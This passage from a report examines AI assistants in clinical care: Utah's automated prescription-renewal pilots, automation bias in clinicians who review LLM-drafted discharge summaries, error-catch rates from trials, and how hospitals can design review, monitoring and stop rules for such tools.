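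The second premise depends on how well clinicians review the software's output. It has some support, since clinicians' edits lowered the quality of that output in some studies. But it has to hold for dangerous errors in particular. Review may still be worthwhile if a physician wrongly questions 50 sound renewals but stops one that would have put a patient in hospital.

Small pilots are least informative about rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of software making 500 decisions without one would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So a perfect record with 500 patients is still compatible with a serious error for about one patient in 170. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the software would need to make about 30,000 decisions in a row without a serious error. This uncertainty matters a great deal for decisions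 about antibiotics in a patient with a possible allergy, but hardly matters for acne creams, because a serious error is unlikely there whatever the software does.

Narrow pilots are also a problem because good results with the patients they admit are not evidence that the software works for those they exclude, and companies have good commercial reasons to widen its use. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

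Some of the relevant facts may also never reach the software. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical board, often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed when they meet again after six months. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who note that nothing public shows that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". A hospital assistant can read both, but neither will show that the invented patient has to stop for breath on the way to the bathroom unless somebody writes it down.

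The objection about accountability challenges the third premise. When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to complain about. The same researchers argue that with automated renewal, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Utah responds by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription and requiring insurance or equivalent funds. These measures may get an injured patient compensated, but they do less to provide someone who can explain the choice, because in the later phases the named physician may never have looked at the case.

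None of these objections defeats the argument for every task. They show that the first premise requires a comparison of patient outcomes on a task where serious errors are either very unlikely or frequent enough to count. Utah's pilots could eventually provide that comparison for renewals, but they haven't yet.

### What at discharge resembles a renewal

Utah's office excludes emergency care, acute care and unstable patients. It is more reluctant to allow a test when a mistake could do more serious and lasting damage. A patient leaving hospital after pneumonia is close to the excluded group, but some of the tasks in her discharge would qualify for a test.

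Booking a repeat scan that a radiologist has already recommended is probably the best task for an assistant to act on. An unnecessary booking is easy to cancel, and the usual failure is that nobody books the scan. An assistant that placed the request and told the GP would be carrying out a clinician's advice, provided it copied the interval from the report rather than working one out.

Continuing apixaban at the same dose seems even closer to a Utah renewal, because a doctor chose the drug long ago. But the renewal pilots rest on the assumption that little has changed, and she has just been seriously ill. The right dose depends partly on her kidney function, so software would have to check a recent blood test and refer the case to a pharmacist if the result had changed.

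The antibiotic is a new choice for an acute illness. A hospital could write a narrow pathway for it, as Nolla did for acne, covering patients with uncomplicated pneumonia and no recorded allergy. The invented patient would not qualify, because she has a recorded allergy and such a pathway does not include assessing whether an allergy is real.

Deciding whether a patient is ready to leave and where she should go has almost nothing in common with a renewal. There is no earlier decision to repeat, much of the evidence is at the bedside, and the patient's wishes can properly outweigh the prediction. The choice is also hard to reverse, because by the time a patient proves too weak to manage at home, someone else is in her bed.

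## What clinicians' review catches and misses

Hospitals usually don't let an assistant act alone. A clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. The common view is that this keeps the decision human, since the clinician could have changed any line and each line takes effect because the clinician accepted it.

A clinician's power to change a line in the draft matters only if they would use it when the line is wrong. That requires enough time to check the draft, access to the information behind it, the knowledge to recognise a mistake, and the willingness to overrule the software. The mistake also has to be visible to someone reading the draft. If one of these conditions fails, the others may not help. A pharmacist with a free hour and the whole record open will still leave ibuprofen on the invented patient's medication list if they assume the assistant has already checked it.

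### Automation bias

The pharmacist's mistake is an example of automation bias, the excessive reliance on software that FDA warns about in its guidance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because nothing prompted them. For example, a draft discharge summary might list ibuprofen as a current medicine, and a doctor who knew the ward had stopped it might not remove it. Or the draft might omit a repeat scan, and the doctor might sign it because no flag appeared. The same doctor might have remembered the scan when writing the summary from scratch, because a writer has to decide what to include, while someone reading a finished draft may check only whether its statements are right.

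According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and bias by how people divide their attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about. This needn't be laziness, since a doctor with six patients to discharge has good reason to focus elsewhere if the software is usually right.

Clinicians can be much less accurate when an AI suggestion is wrong than when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,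 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Language models have a similar effect, though the measured differences are smaller. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

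That trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. It still shows that training doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Experience seems to protect them better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a randomised simulation in breast imaging, found that residents (doctors in specialist training) at the higher of two training levels were much less susceptible (odds ratio 0.09), but it included only about 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), in which suggestions arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient, also reports a sign of overreliance.

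A trial with real patients suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did hardly better than chance, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

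### Errors that survived sign-off in an emergency department

The most relevant trial for discharge drafts compared what the model wrote with what clinicians signed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports its results, which the researchers posted as a preprint in October 2026. They randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, clinicians reviewed drafts written by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 in the template group and 58 in the model group.

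Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had added 22 statements that the record did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only 6 (27%). So 20 errors of these two kinds remained after sign-off, 16 of them wrong expansions.

A plausible explanation is that an unsupported addition conflicts with what the clinician remembers. Someone who has just examined a child will notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because the draft no longer shows the original, and the new words usually fit the sentence. Suppose the ward's note on the invented patient reads "PT before discharge", meaning physiotherapy, and the draft says that she needs a prothrombin time. She takes apixaban, so a clotting test looks sensible. A doctor reading quickly would have no reason to question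 it, and nobody would check whether she can manage the stairs.

On the influence account, the assistant was mostly supporting the clinicians when it made unsupported additions, because they would usually have caught a bad one, but it mostly decided what the document said when it interpreted abbreviations. The same people reviewed the same drafts, so a single verdict on whether review works would have hidden this difference.

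The trial is small, with 22 errors of each kind. Assuming the errors are independent, the true share caught could plausibly be from 61% to 93% for unsupported additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. Nearly a quarter of the children who entered the trial are missing from the analysis, which could have affected the results in either direction.

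In both groups, reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential. But 58 drafts are too few to rule out rare harm. If one document in 20 contained a serious error, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result may also not hold for a 74-year-old with pneumonia and atrial fibrillation, because children in an emergency department tend to have shorter records and fewer medicines.

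### Half a minute per note

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, measured how long review took and how it affected the text. Six emergency physicians at a Seoul hospital wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases manually. After an hour's break, they received the same cases in a different order, with drafts from a small model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's notes. Three other physicians then scored the manual notes, the drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

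| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but less complete and slightly less correct. Physicians who shorten a text will lose some facts, which may have been acceptable here because the edited notes were as useful as the drafts. The fall in correctness is harder to justify, but the evidence for it is weaker, because the raters agreed poorly on correctness and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case.

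Physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a model's draft note, compared with 69.5 seconds to write one by hand. Half a minute is enough to read a short draft and tidy its wording, but hardly enough to open the record and check the draft against it. These physicians had at least seen each case earlier in the day, yet for five of the six, the edited notes were closer to the model's draft than to what they had written themselves about an hour earlier.

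Review worked much better in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 eye doctors prepared documents for six simulated patients. On a scale from 0 to 10, edited LLM drafts of discharge summaries averaged 7.8, summaries written by hand 6.9 and unedited drafts 6.0. Edited referral letters averaged 8.0 and unedited ones 5.3, a wider gap than for discharge summaries.

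The Kyoto drafts came from a small Google model and had more room for improvement than the Korean ones, but the doctors also spent far longer on them, roughly six and a half minutes per summary. The time they saved compared with writing by hand was not statistically significant. The documents were too different for a strict comparison, but the two studies are consistent with the suspicion that thorough review uses up much of the time the assistant is meant to save.

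### Information the reviewer doesn't have

Review works best when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical speech into notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. When software mishears a dictated sentence, the text often reads oddly, and the doctor who dictated it can remember what they said.

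A ward doctor has no such memory of most of the record behind a discharge draft. The doctor who signs the invented patient's draft may have seen her that morning and can easily correct a wrong statement about her breathing, but may never have opened the radiologist's report or the 2019 letter. Checking facts from those documents requires opening them, however carefully the doctor reads the draft.

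Omissions are also hard to see, as *For the record* points out. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts, then checked whether the physicians' handwritten notes included the same facts. In 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%), the fact was also missing.

The researchers concluded that the missing facts were probably unimportant. They may be right, but the physicians may also have overlooked the same facts as the model. Both can easily miss a fact that appears once, in an unlikely place, such as the recommendation about the nodule at the end of a report on a scan ordered for another reason. If this explanation is correct, reviewers would be least likely to repair the omissions that models are most likely to make.

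### Knowing better and saying so

Some errors are visible to anyone with the right knowledge. The Korean model produced one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to generalize from, but the result is consistent with the mammography experiment, and it matters because junior doctors write many of the discharge summaries.

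If clinicians reliably removed a model's errors and kept its good advice, a clinician with a model should outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, two by Goh and colleagues and one by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed or managed cases with a language model's help. The combination wasn't clearly better than the model alone in any of them. But these were test cases, and on a ward the physician can also look at the patient.

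Clinicians' knowledge also helps only if they act on it, and evidence that seems to support the software can make them less likely to do so. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions alone. The physicians then saw a model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they abandoned 23 right answers while correcting 110 wrong ones.

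In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not randomise the citations, and a physician who is already wavering may judge a source more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But a draft that links each line to a source could also make doctors more likely to accept an error. A doctor who clicks on "ibuprofen" and finds it on the home medication list may feel reassured, even if the list is out of date.

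These physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. A doctor who opens a finished discharge draft usually hasn't committed to one, and so has less of a position of their own to defend.

### What the Kenyan clinicians left alone

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya responded to GPT-4o's comments in their daily work. The clinicians could press a button to get comments on their notes about a patient. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. A panel of physicians later examined 1,469 of these consultations from the summer of 2024.

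The panel found potentially harmful recommendations from the model in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of those, the recommendation reached the final notes, 25 times in full and 42 times in part. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 917 consultations (62%), and in 362 they kept their own potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model. By the study's calculation, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice.

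This pattern is hard to explain as simple deference to the software, because clinicians should then have accepted the good advice too. A later audit suggests an explanation. The panel had classed 37 of the 115 cases as major, and in most of these the model had endorsed or failed to correct something already in the clinician's notes, rather than proposing anything harmful itself. Many were also matters of judgement, and a single evaluator had contributed ten. If the minor cases were similar, much of the harmful "advice" in the final notes had been there from the start and nobody had removed it.

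On this reading, the study shows more about clinicians' reluctance to change existing text than about their obedience to AI. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians had written the text themselves, so leaving it alone meant ignoring the model, whereas at discharge the assistant writes the draft, so leaving it alone means accepting whatever the model wrote. The same reluctance would make clinicians look independent in the first system and compliant in the second.

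### Why counting edits does not measure safety

In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts and still missed 16 of the 22 wrong expansions. A hospital can easily count how many drafts its clinicians change, but a high figure doesn't prove that they are reading the drafts carefully.

Many edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians correcting names, doses and details of tests, but also turning paragraphs into bullet points, moving a patient's surgical history to another heading, and cutting repetition. One doctor could make all of these kinds of edits to the invented patient's draft and leave the ibuprofen in place, while another deleted only the ibuprofen. The first doctor would seem the more careful reviewer if review were measured by the number of edits.

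A low number of edits is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the draft was good or that the reader was inattentive. When residents at New York University edited summaries of 100 admissions, they changed less of the AI's text than of text by other physicians, although the AI's text contained more fabrications. Reviewers probably rewrite fluent text less, whether or not it is accurate.

Edits can also do harm. The Korean physicians removed some correct information along with the clutter, and counting edits doesn't show whether a deletion removed a fact or an error. Measuring what review achieves requires comparing both the draft and the signed version with the record, as the paediatric researchers did.

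### The arithmetic of residual error

A residual error is one that remains in the document after sign-off. If *e* is the number of drafts with an error and *c* is the share of those errors that clinicians catch, then *e* × (1 − *c*) drafts still contain one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each, and clinicians catch errors at the rates seen in the paediatric trial.

| If every error is | Share caught | Drafts still wrong after sign-off | Plausible range |
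|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupported addition | 82% | 18 | 7 to 39 |
| A wrong abbreviation | 27% | 73 | 52 to 87 |

A ward that sends six patients home a day would sign 1,000 drafts in about five and a half months. If 18 errors remained in those drafts after review, the ward would send one out about every nine days, compared with every two or three days if 73 remained, even with the same staff and the same model error rate.

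Clinicians' vigilance may also depend on the error rate, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking. Suppose the hospital buys a better model and only 40 drafts in 1,000 contain an unsupported addition. If clinicians still catch 82% of these errors, about seven remain after sign-off. If they catch only 27%, about 29 remain, more than the 18 that remained with the worse model. Fewer errors remain than before only if clinicians catch more than 55% of the new model's errors. Nobody has shown that vigilance at discharge falls this far, but a hospital that measures only draft quality would not notice if it did.

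### Whether residual errors matter

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue, with considerable support from the evidence, that most of these errors are trivial and that clinicians make plenty of their own. The paediatric trial found no serious discrepancy, and follow-up reviews in Kenya found no patient harmed by the model's advice. Before the Kenyan clinicians consulted the model, 37% of their notes already raised a safety concern, and in 9% the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The model's advice removed a risk in 67 consultations and reduced one in another 51, compared with 67 in which harmful advice reached the notes.

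Comparisons of documents support the same conclusion. Edited drafts scored higher than handwritten notes on all four measures in Seoul, and higher on overall quality in Kyoto. At Imperial College London, doctors were more willing to approve AI summaries, even unedited ones, than summaries by their colleagues. Requiring review to catch every error before a hospital uses an assistant would hold the assistant to a standard that the hospital's own staff have never met.

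The reply is weaker for new kinds of error. If a junior doctor writes "PT" by hand, a GP who is unsure what it means can ring the ward. If an assistant wrongly expands it to "prothrombin time", the GP sees no ambiguity to ask about. The average quality of summaries can rise while errors like this become more common, and the people who receive the summaries have had no practice in looking for them.

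Nor does the reply establish that the clinician made the decision. It concerns whether patients are better off, and they may well be.

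## What an adequate review requires

FDA's Criterion 4 covers whether software makes independent review possible, but a hospital also needs to know whether anyone carries out that review. A signature is poor evidence of this, since the clinicians in the paediatric trial signed drafts after catching 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. The hospital would do better to write down, for each of the assistant's functions, what the reviewer must look at and what record the check should leave.

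### Summaries, flags and instructions

Each statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from, and the reviewer should open the link for any statement that someone will act on. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes such summaries for patients with heart failure. In a small pilot, physicians who often relied on them reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. The link should also show the date of the source, because a link to the invented patient's old home medication list would otherwise make the ibuprofen look well supported.

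The draft should keep the original abbreviation next to any expansion. The hallucinations that Agweyu and colleagues found in Kenya most often involved wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names. A doctor who sees "PT" beside "prothrombin time" has a chance to question the expansion.

Links don't help with omissions, which may be the more common problem. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians commenting on 147 summaries mentioned omissions 46 times and hallucinations five times. The reviewer therefore needs to search the record separately, preferably before reading the draft. A short checklist keeps this manageable: imaging reports, outstanding results, medicines the ward stopped, and advice from specialists. The heart-failure tool's designers similarly specified in advance which details a summary must contain.

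For a conflict flag, the screen should show both entries with their dates, because the 2019 letter casts doubt on the allergy entry only if that entry is older. The Belgian assistant that Yuksel describes already gives its model the recording date of every allergy and medicine, so that it can identify old entries that may be wrong, and the clinician needs the same dates. The doctor should also record a reason for the resolution that is specific enough for a pharmacist to check later, such as "Took amoxicillin in 2019, patient confirms no reaction", rather than a default option from a menu.

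The reviewer must compare the patient's instructions line by line with the signed medicines list, checking each drug, dose, frequency and last day. Any medicine the ward stopped must be marked as stopped. The reviewer must also check the symptoms that should bring the patient back to hospital against the doctor's signed plan, because the medicines list won't include them. If the plan's only guidance on these symptoms is "return if worse", the doctor has to complete it. The reviewer must make all these checks on the final text, in the language the patient will read.

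### Who reviews, and what needs its own approval

The prescriber should resolve the allergy conflict, because the choice of antibiotic depends on it. A pharmacist is better placed to compare the medicines lists, because he or she has the training and no attachment to the original choice. The nurse who goes through the instructions with the patient can check the criteria for returning to hospital and ask the patient to explain them back. This division gives each task to someone with the relevant knowledge, but a small hospital may have to arrange it differently.

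The doctor who signs the summary should either check it for omissions or name the person who did. If the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each assume that a colleague has read the radiologist's report, all three will review the summary without noticing that it omits the nodule.

One click can reasonably approve the admission date and the account of routine physiotherapy. It should never approve any of these:

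- a medicine that someone has started, stopped or changed;
- a change to an allergy entry;
- the follow-up of an abnormal finding or an outstanding result;
- the symptoms for which the patient should seek help.

Nor should anyone approve several patients' drafts together. The table applies these requirements to the faulty drafts for the invented patient.

| Check | Reviewer | What it should reveal |
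|---|---|---|
| Open the dated source of each statement that matters | Ward doctor | The ibuprofen entry comes from an old home list, and a later ward note stops the drug |
| Search the record for facts the summary omits | Ward doctor | A radiologist recommended a repeat scan for the nodule |
| Compare both allergy entries and record a reason | Prescriber | The letter may predate the allergy entry, so the dates matter |
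| Compare the instructions with the medicines list | Pharmacist | "Until you feel better" should be three more days, and ibuprofen should not restart after the antibiotics |
| Compare follow-up and return criteria with the plan | Nurse | Nobody has booked the scan, and worsening breathlessness is missing |

Even a careful review may not settle everything. If the allergy entry has no date and the patient remembers no reaction, the prescriber still has to make a judgement and should say so when recording the reason.

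### Software that tells reviewers where to look

Software can mark the sentences most likely to be wrong or missing. It is hard to decide how many to mark, because a cautious setting marks most of the page and a lax one misses errors. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a way to set the level so that the rate of missed errors stays under a limit the hospital chooses. It works roughly as follows:

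1. Collect a sample of records with AI summaries, and label every unsupported statement and every important omission. The researchers had GPT-5 do this and compared some of its labels with those of two clinicians.
2. Have a cheaper model rate each sentence five times and average the ratings. It rates how well the record supports each sentence of the summary. It also rates how important each sentence of the record is, and whether the summary covers it.
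3. Choose a limit for missed errors. The researchers mostly used 15%.
4. Try different cut-offs on the labelled sample, and keep one that marks few sentences while staying within the limit, with a margin for chance.
5. Apply the cut-offs to new summaries, marking doubtful statements in the summary and apparently missing facts in the record.

The 15% means different things for the two kinds of error. For unsupported statements, the method aims for at most 15% of summaries to contain one that the software has not marked. For omissions, it aims to leave at most 15% unmarked in an average document, with 95% confidence, which requires at least 19 labelled documents. Even with no misses, 18 documents would leave a probability of 0.85¹⁸, or about 5.4%, just over the permitted 5%.

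The guarantee holds only on average, so it doesn't apply to any individual patient. It is also limited to documents like those in the sample, as judged by GPT-5's labels. A hospital that sets the cut-offs using records from short stays can't assume they work for a 74-year-old with a long record.

On one hospital's records, the software marked about eight sentences per discharge summary as possibly unsupported, which is a practical number to check, and caught 95% of those that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. But to control omissions, it marked about 236 of the 358 sentences in an average record. Reading those two-thirds may save a doctor little time compared with reading the whole record.

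The researchers also had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half of them with the tool. The share of omissions that came to the reviewer's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in time, but the higher figure includes every omission the tool marked, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The share that clinicians themselves highlighted rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the tool. The tool therefore showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no good evidence yet that it led to better summaries.

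The tool can't replace the separate search either. It marked 56.7% of all the omissions, and the clinicians using it found another 22.3%, or about half of those it had missed. They would presumably find fewer if they began to treat unmarked text as safe.

### Grading errors by likelihood and harm

No hospital can guard equally against every error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) grades errors with a method borrowed from medical device safety. Doctors first class an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They then grade how likely it is, on a five-level scale from under 1% to over 90%, and how much harm it could do. The harm scale runs from a brief, minor injury to one patient up to several deaths, with one death in the second-highest grade. The two grades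 together give a risk score.

Drafts would be likely to omit a physiotherapy visit, but this could do almost no harm. Omitting the nodule would be rarer but could lead to the patient's death, so that error should have its own safeguard even if it occurs in only a few drafts in a hundred.

The team tested the framework on 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock GP consultations. Of the 191 sentences with hallucinations, 44% were major errors, compared with 17% of the 1,712 omissions. The team stresses that hallucinations are more often dangerous. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), which is another reason to search for omissions separately.

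Each version of the system produced only 25 notes, too few to establish that an error is rare. One version made no major omissions, but a version that made them in 11% of its notes would still produce 25 notes without any about 5% of the time. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. GP consultations are also much shorter than most hospital records.

### Testing the configuration as well as the model

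The same study shows how much the rest of the system matters. In one experiment, the team added a seemingly sensible step in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from each consultation before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier version that used the same model and the same 25 consultations.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions under six conditions. The models received only the question in some conditions, and in others also received a clinician's explanation or passages that software had retrieved from a radiology website. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement.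 Model family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 8%.

| Condition | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Confident, risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Simple retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Retrieval in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

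Multi-step retrieval gave more correct answers than simple retrieval but also gave dangerous answers more often, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have chosen the riskier system.

These figures suggest that a test of a model in one configuration is weak evidence about the same model in another. They don't show that the choice of model hardly matters. The clinician who wrote the explanations knew the right answers, so two of the six conditions nearly gave the answer away, which inflates the effect of the condition. The 8% also leaves out differences between large and small models of the same family. And picking one of four or five options differs greatly from summarising a hospital stay.

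At discharge, the configuration includes the prompt and the choice of documents. The Belgian system gives its model up to 20 documents from the hospital and the ten most recent from other providers. Its designers assumed that discharge letters contain everything clinicians need to know about a patient's history. With those document limits, the model might well not receive the invented patient's 2019 letter. If her discharge summary omits the nodule, the next hospital's assistant, working from that summary, could omit it too.

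Published studies can't replace a local test. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested their system on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. A hospital should test the complete assistant on its own records, including those from long stays, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the retrieval. The Belgian hospital tests each new model on medical exam questions and on its own standard tasks, then has selected physicians use it for a set period before everyone gets it. The last two steps are more informative because the exam questions test only the model, not the complete assistant.

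### What happens when monitoring relies on volunteers

The Belgian hospital also shows why monitoring can't depend on clinicians volunteering their opinions. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians could rate any answer with a couple of clicks, and they rated 47 of 815 (5.8%). After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 users submitted only 190 ratings in five months, covering less than 1% of the answers. Yuksel and colleagues suspect the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen.

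The comments were still valuable. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports, and the team traced a missing result to a fault in how the system indexed pathology reports. But a physician who gives no feedback may have found the answer good, found it good enough, or been busy. Positive ratings can also mislead. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up and then complained that it had not transcribed a surgical procedure accurately. Yuksel and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

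### Comparing, planting errors and stopping

The basic check for discharge drafts is to take a random sample each month and compare each draft and its signed version with the record, as in the paediatric study.

Software can extend the check to every document. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained language models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, then ran them on 107,000. The models agreed closely with the clinicians and revealed trends that sampling had missed. A hospital could use such a monitor to spot a ward whose summaries are getting worse. People would still need to check summaries against the record, since a summary that omits the nodule can look good.

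A hospital can measure review more directly by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. It could put a stopped medicine back on one draft, remove a follow-up scan from another and expand an abbreviation wrongly in a third. It should report the results for each kind of error separately. Using drafts for patients who have already gone home is safest, though reviewers may be more careful when they know it is an exercise. Planting errors in live drafts would be more realistic, but it is acceptable only if someone reliably intercepts every missed error before the document leaves the ward.

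Testing reviewers requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If they catch 16 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%.

The hospital should also decide in advance when to switch a function off, because people find reasons to continue once they depend on a tool. Suppose it accepts serious errors in 1% of signed summaries, checks 100 each month, and pauses the assistant if it finds four or more with serious errors. If the true rate is 1%, this rule causes a needless pause in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule causes a pause in about 74% of months, so the hospital would probably detect the rise within a month or two. Some events should stop a function at once, such as a missed drug allergy that seriously harms a patient, or an untested change of model.

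### What hospital standards ask for

In 2025, Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They ask hospitals to make named people responsible for monitoring, test tools regularly, and agree with suppliers on how they will report changes. They also ask hospitals to record harm and near misses involving AI as patient safety events, and to share them confidentially with an independent organisation so that others can learn from them. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, likewise wants clear responsibility for the risks for as long as a tool is in use.

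The guidance also calls for more frequent checks of tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than of tools that help with documentation. This rule is sensible for most software, but a hospital could easily classify a discharge assistant as a documentation tool and check it only occasionally. The guidance suggests asking how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. An assistant that could omit the nodule from a summary should get the more frequent checks on both counts.

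CHAI (2026) has since published playbooks with baseline controls for hospitals, and Joint Commission has launched a voluntary certification. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network in July. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* explains that the certificate covers the organisation and does not validate any AI product, so a patient can't infer from it that the hospital's discharge assistant is accurate.

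In England, the grades that Asgari and colleagues use would fit into the hazard log that NHS England requires for AI scribes. But neither the American nor the English guidance sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so each hospital has to choose its own.

### Whether review uses up the time saved

A review this thorough could take up much of the time that the assistant was meant to save. The reviews in the *CARE* study took about 11 minutes each, or more than an hour for six patients. A doctor might need 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary unaided, so the assistant might save only about 4 minutes on the quickest summaries. Stanford's time saving was modest even without these extra checks. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, which covered 919 messages at a large academic hospital, physicians who used much of the AI's draft took 153 seconds per reply, compared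 with 157 for those who started from a blank page.

But most of the checks above are part of discharge even without an assistant. A doctor who writes a summary by hand still has to read the record, and a pharmacist still has to reconcile the medicines. The assistant can save the typing and some of the searching. If a ward saves much more time than that, its doctors have probably stopped reading the record.

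A hospital can also limit the work of review by checking most closely where an error would do the most harm, and by using the assistant for fewer tasks where staff are short. On a short-stay unit with one doctor and no pharmacist, the assistant could still flag allergy conflicts and list imaging reports that recommend follow-up, while the doctor writes the summary.

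## What a clinician's signature means in law

A clinician's signature has legal consequences even if nobody reviewed the document to the hospital's standard. The signature shows who must answer for the document, but it is much less clear whether it also protects the hospital or the software company.

### Who has to sign

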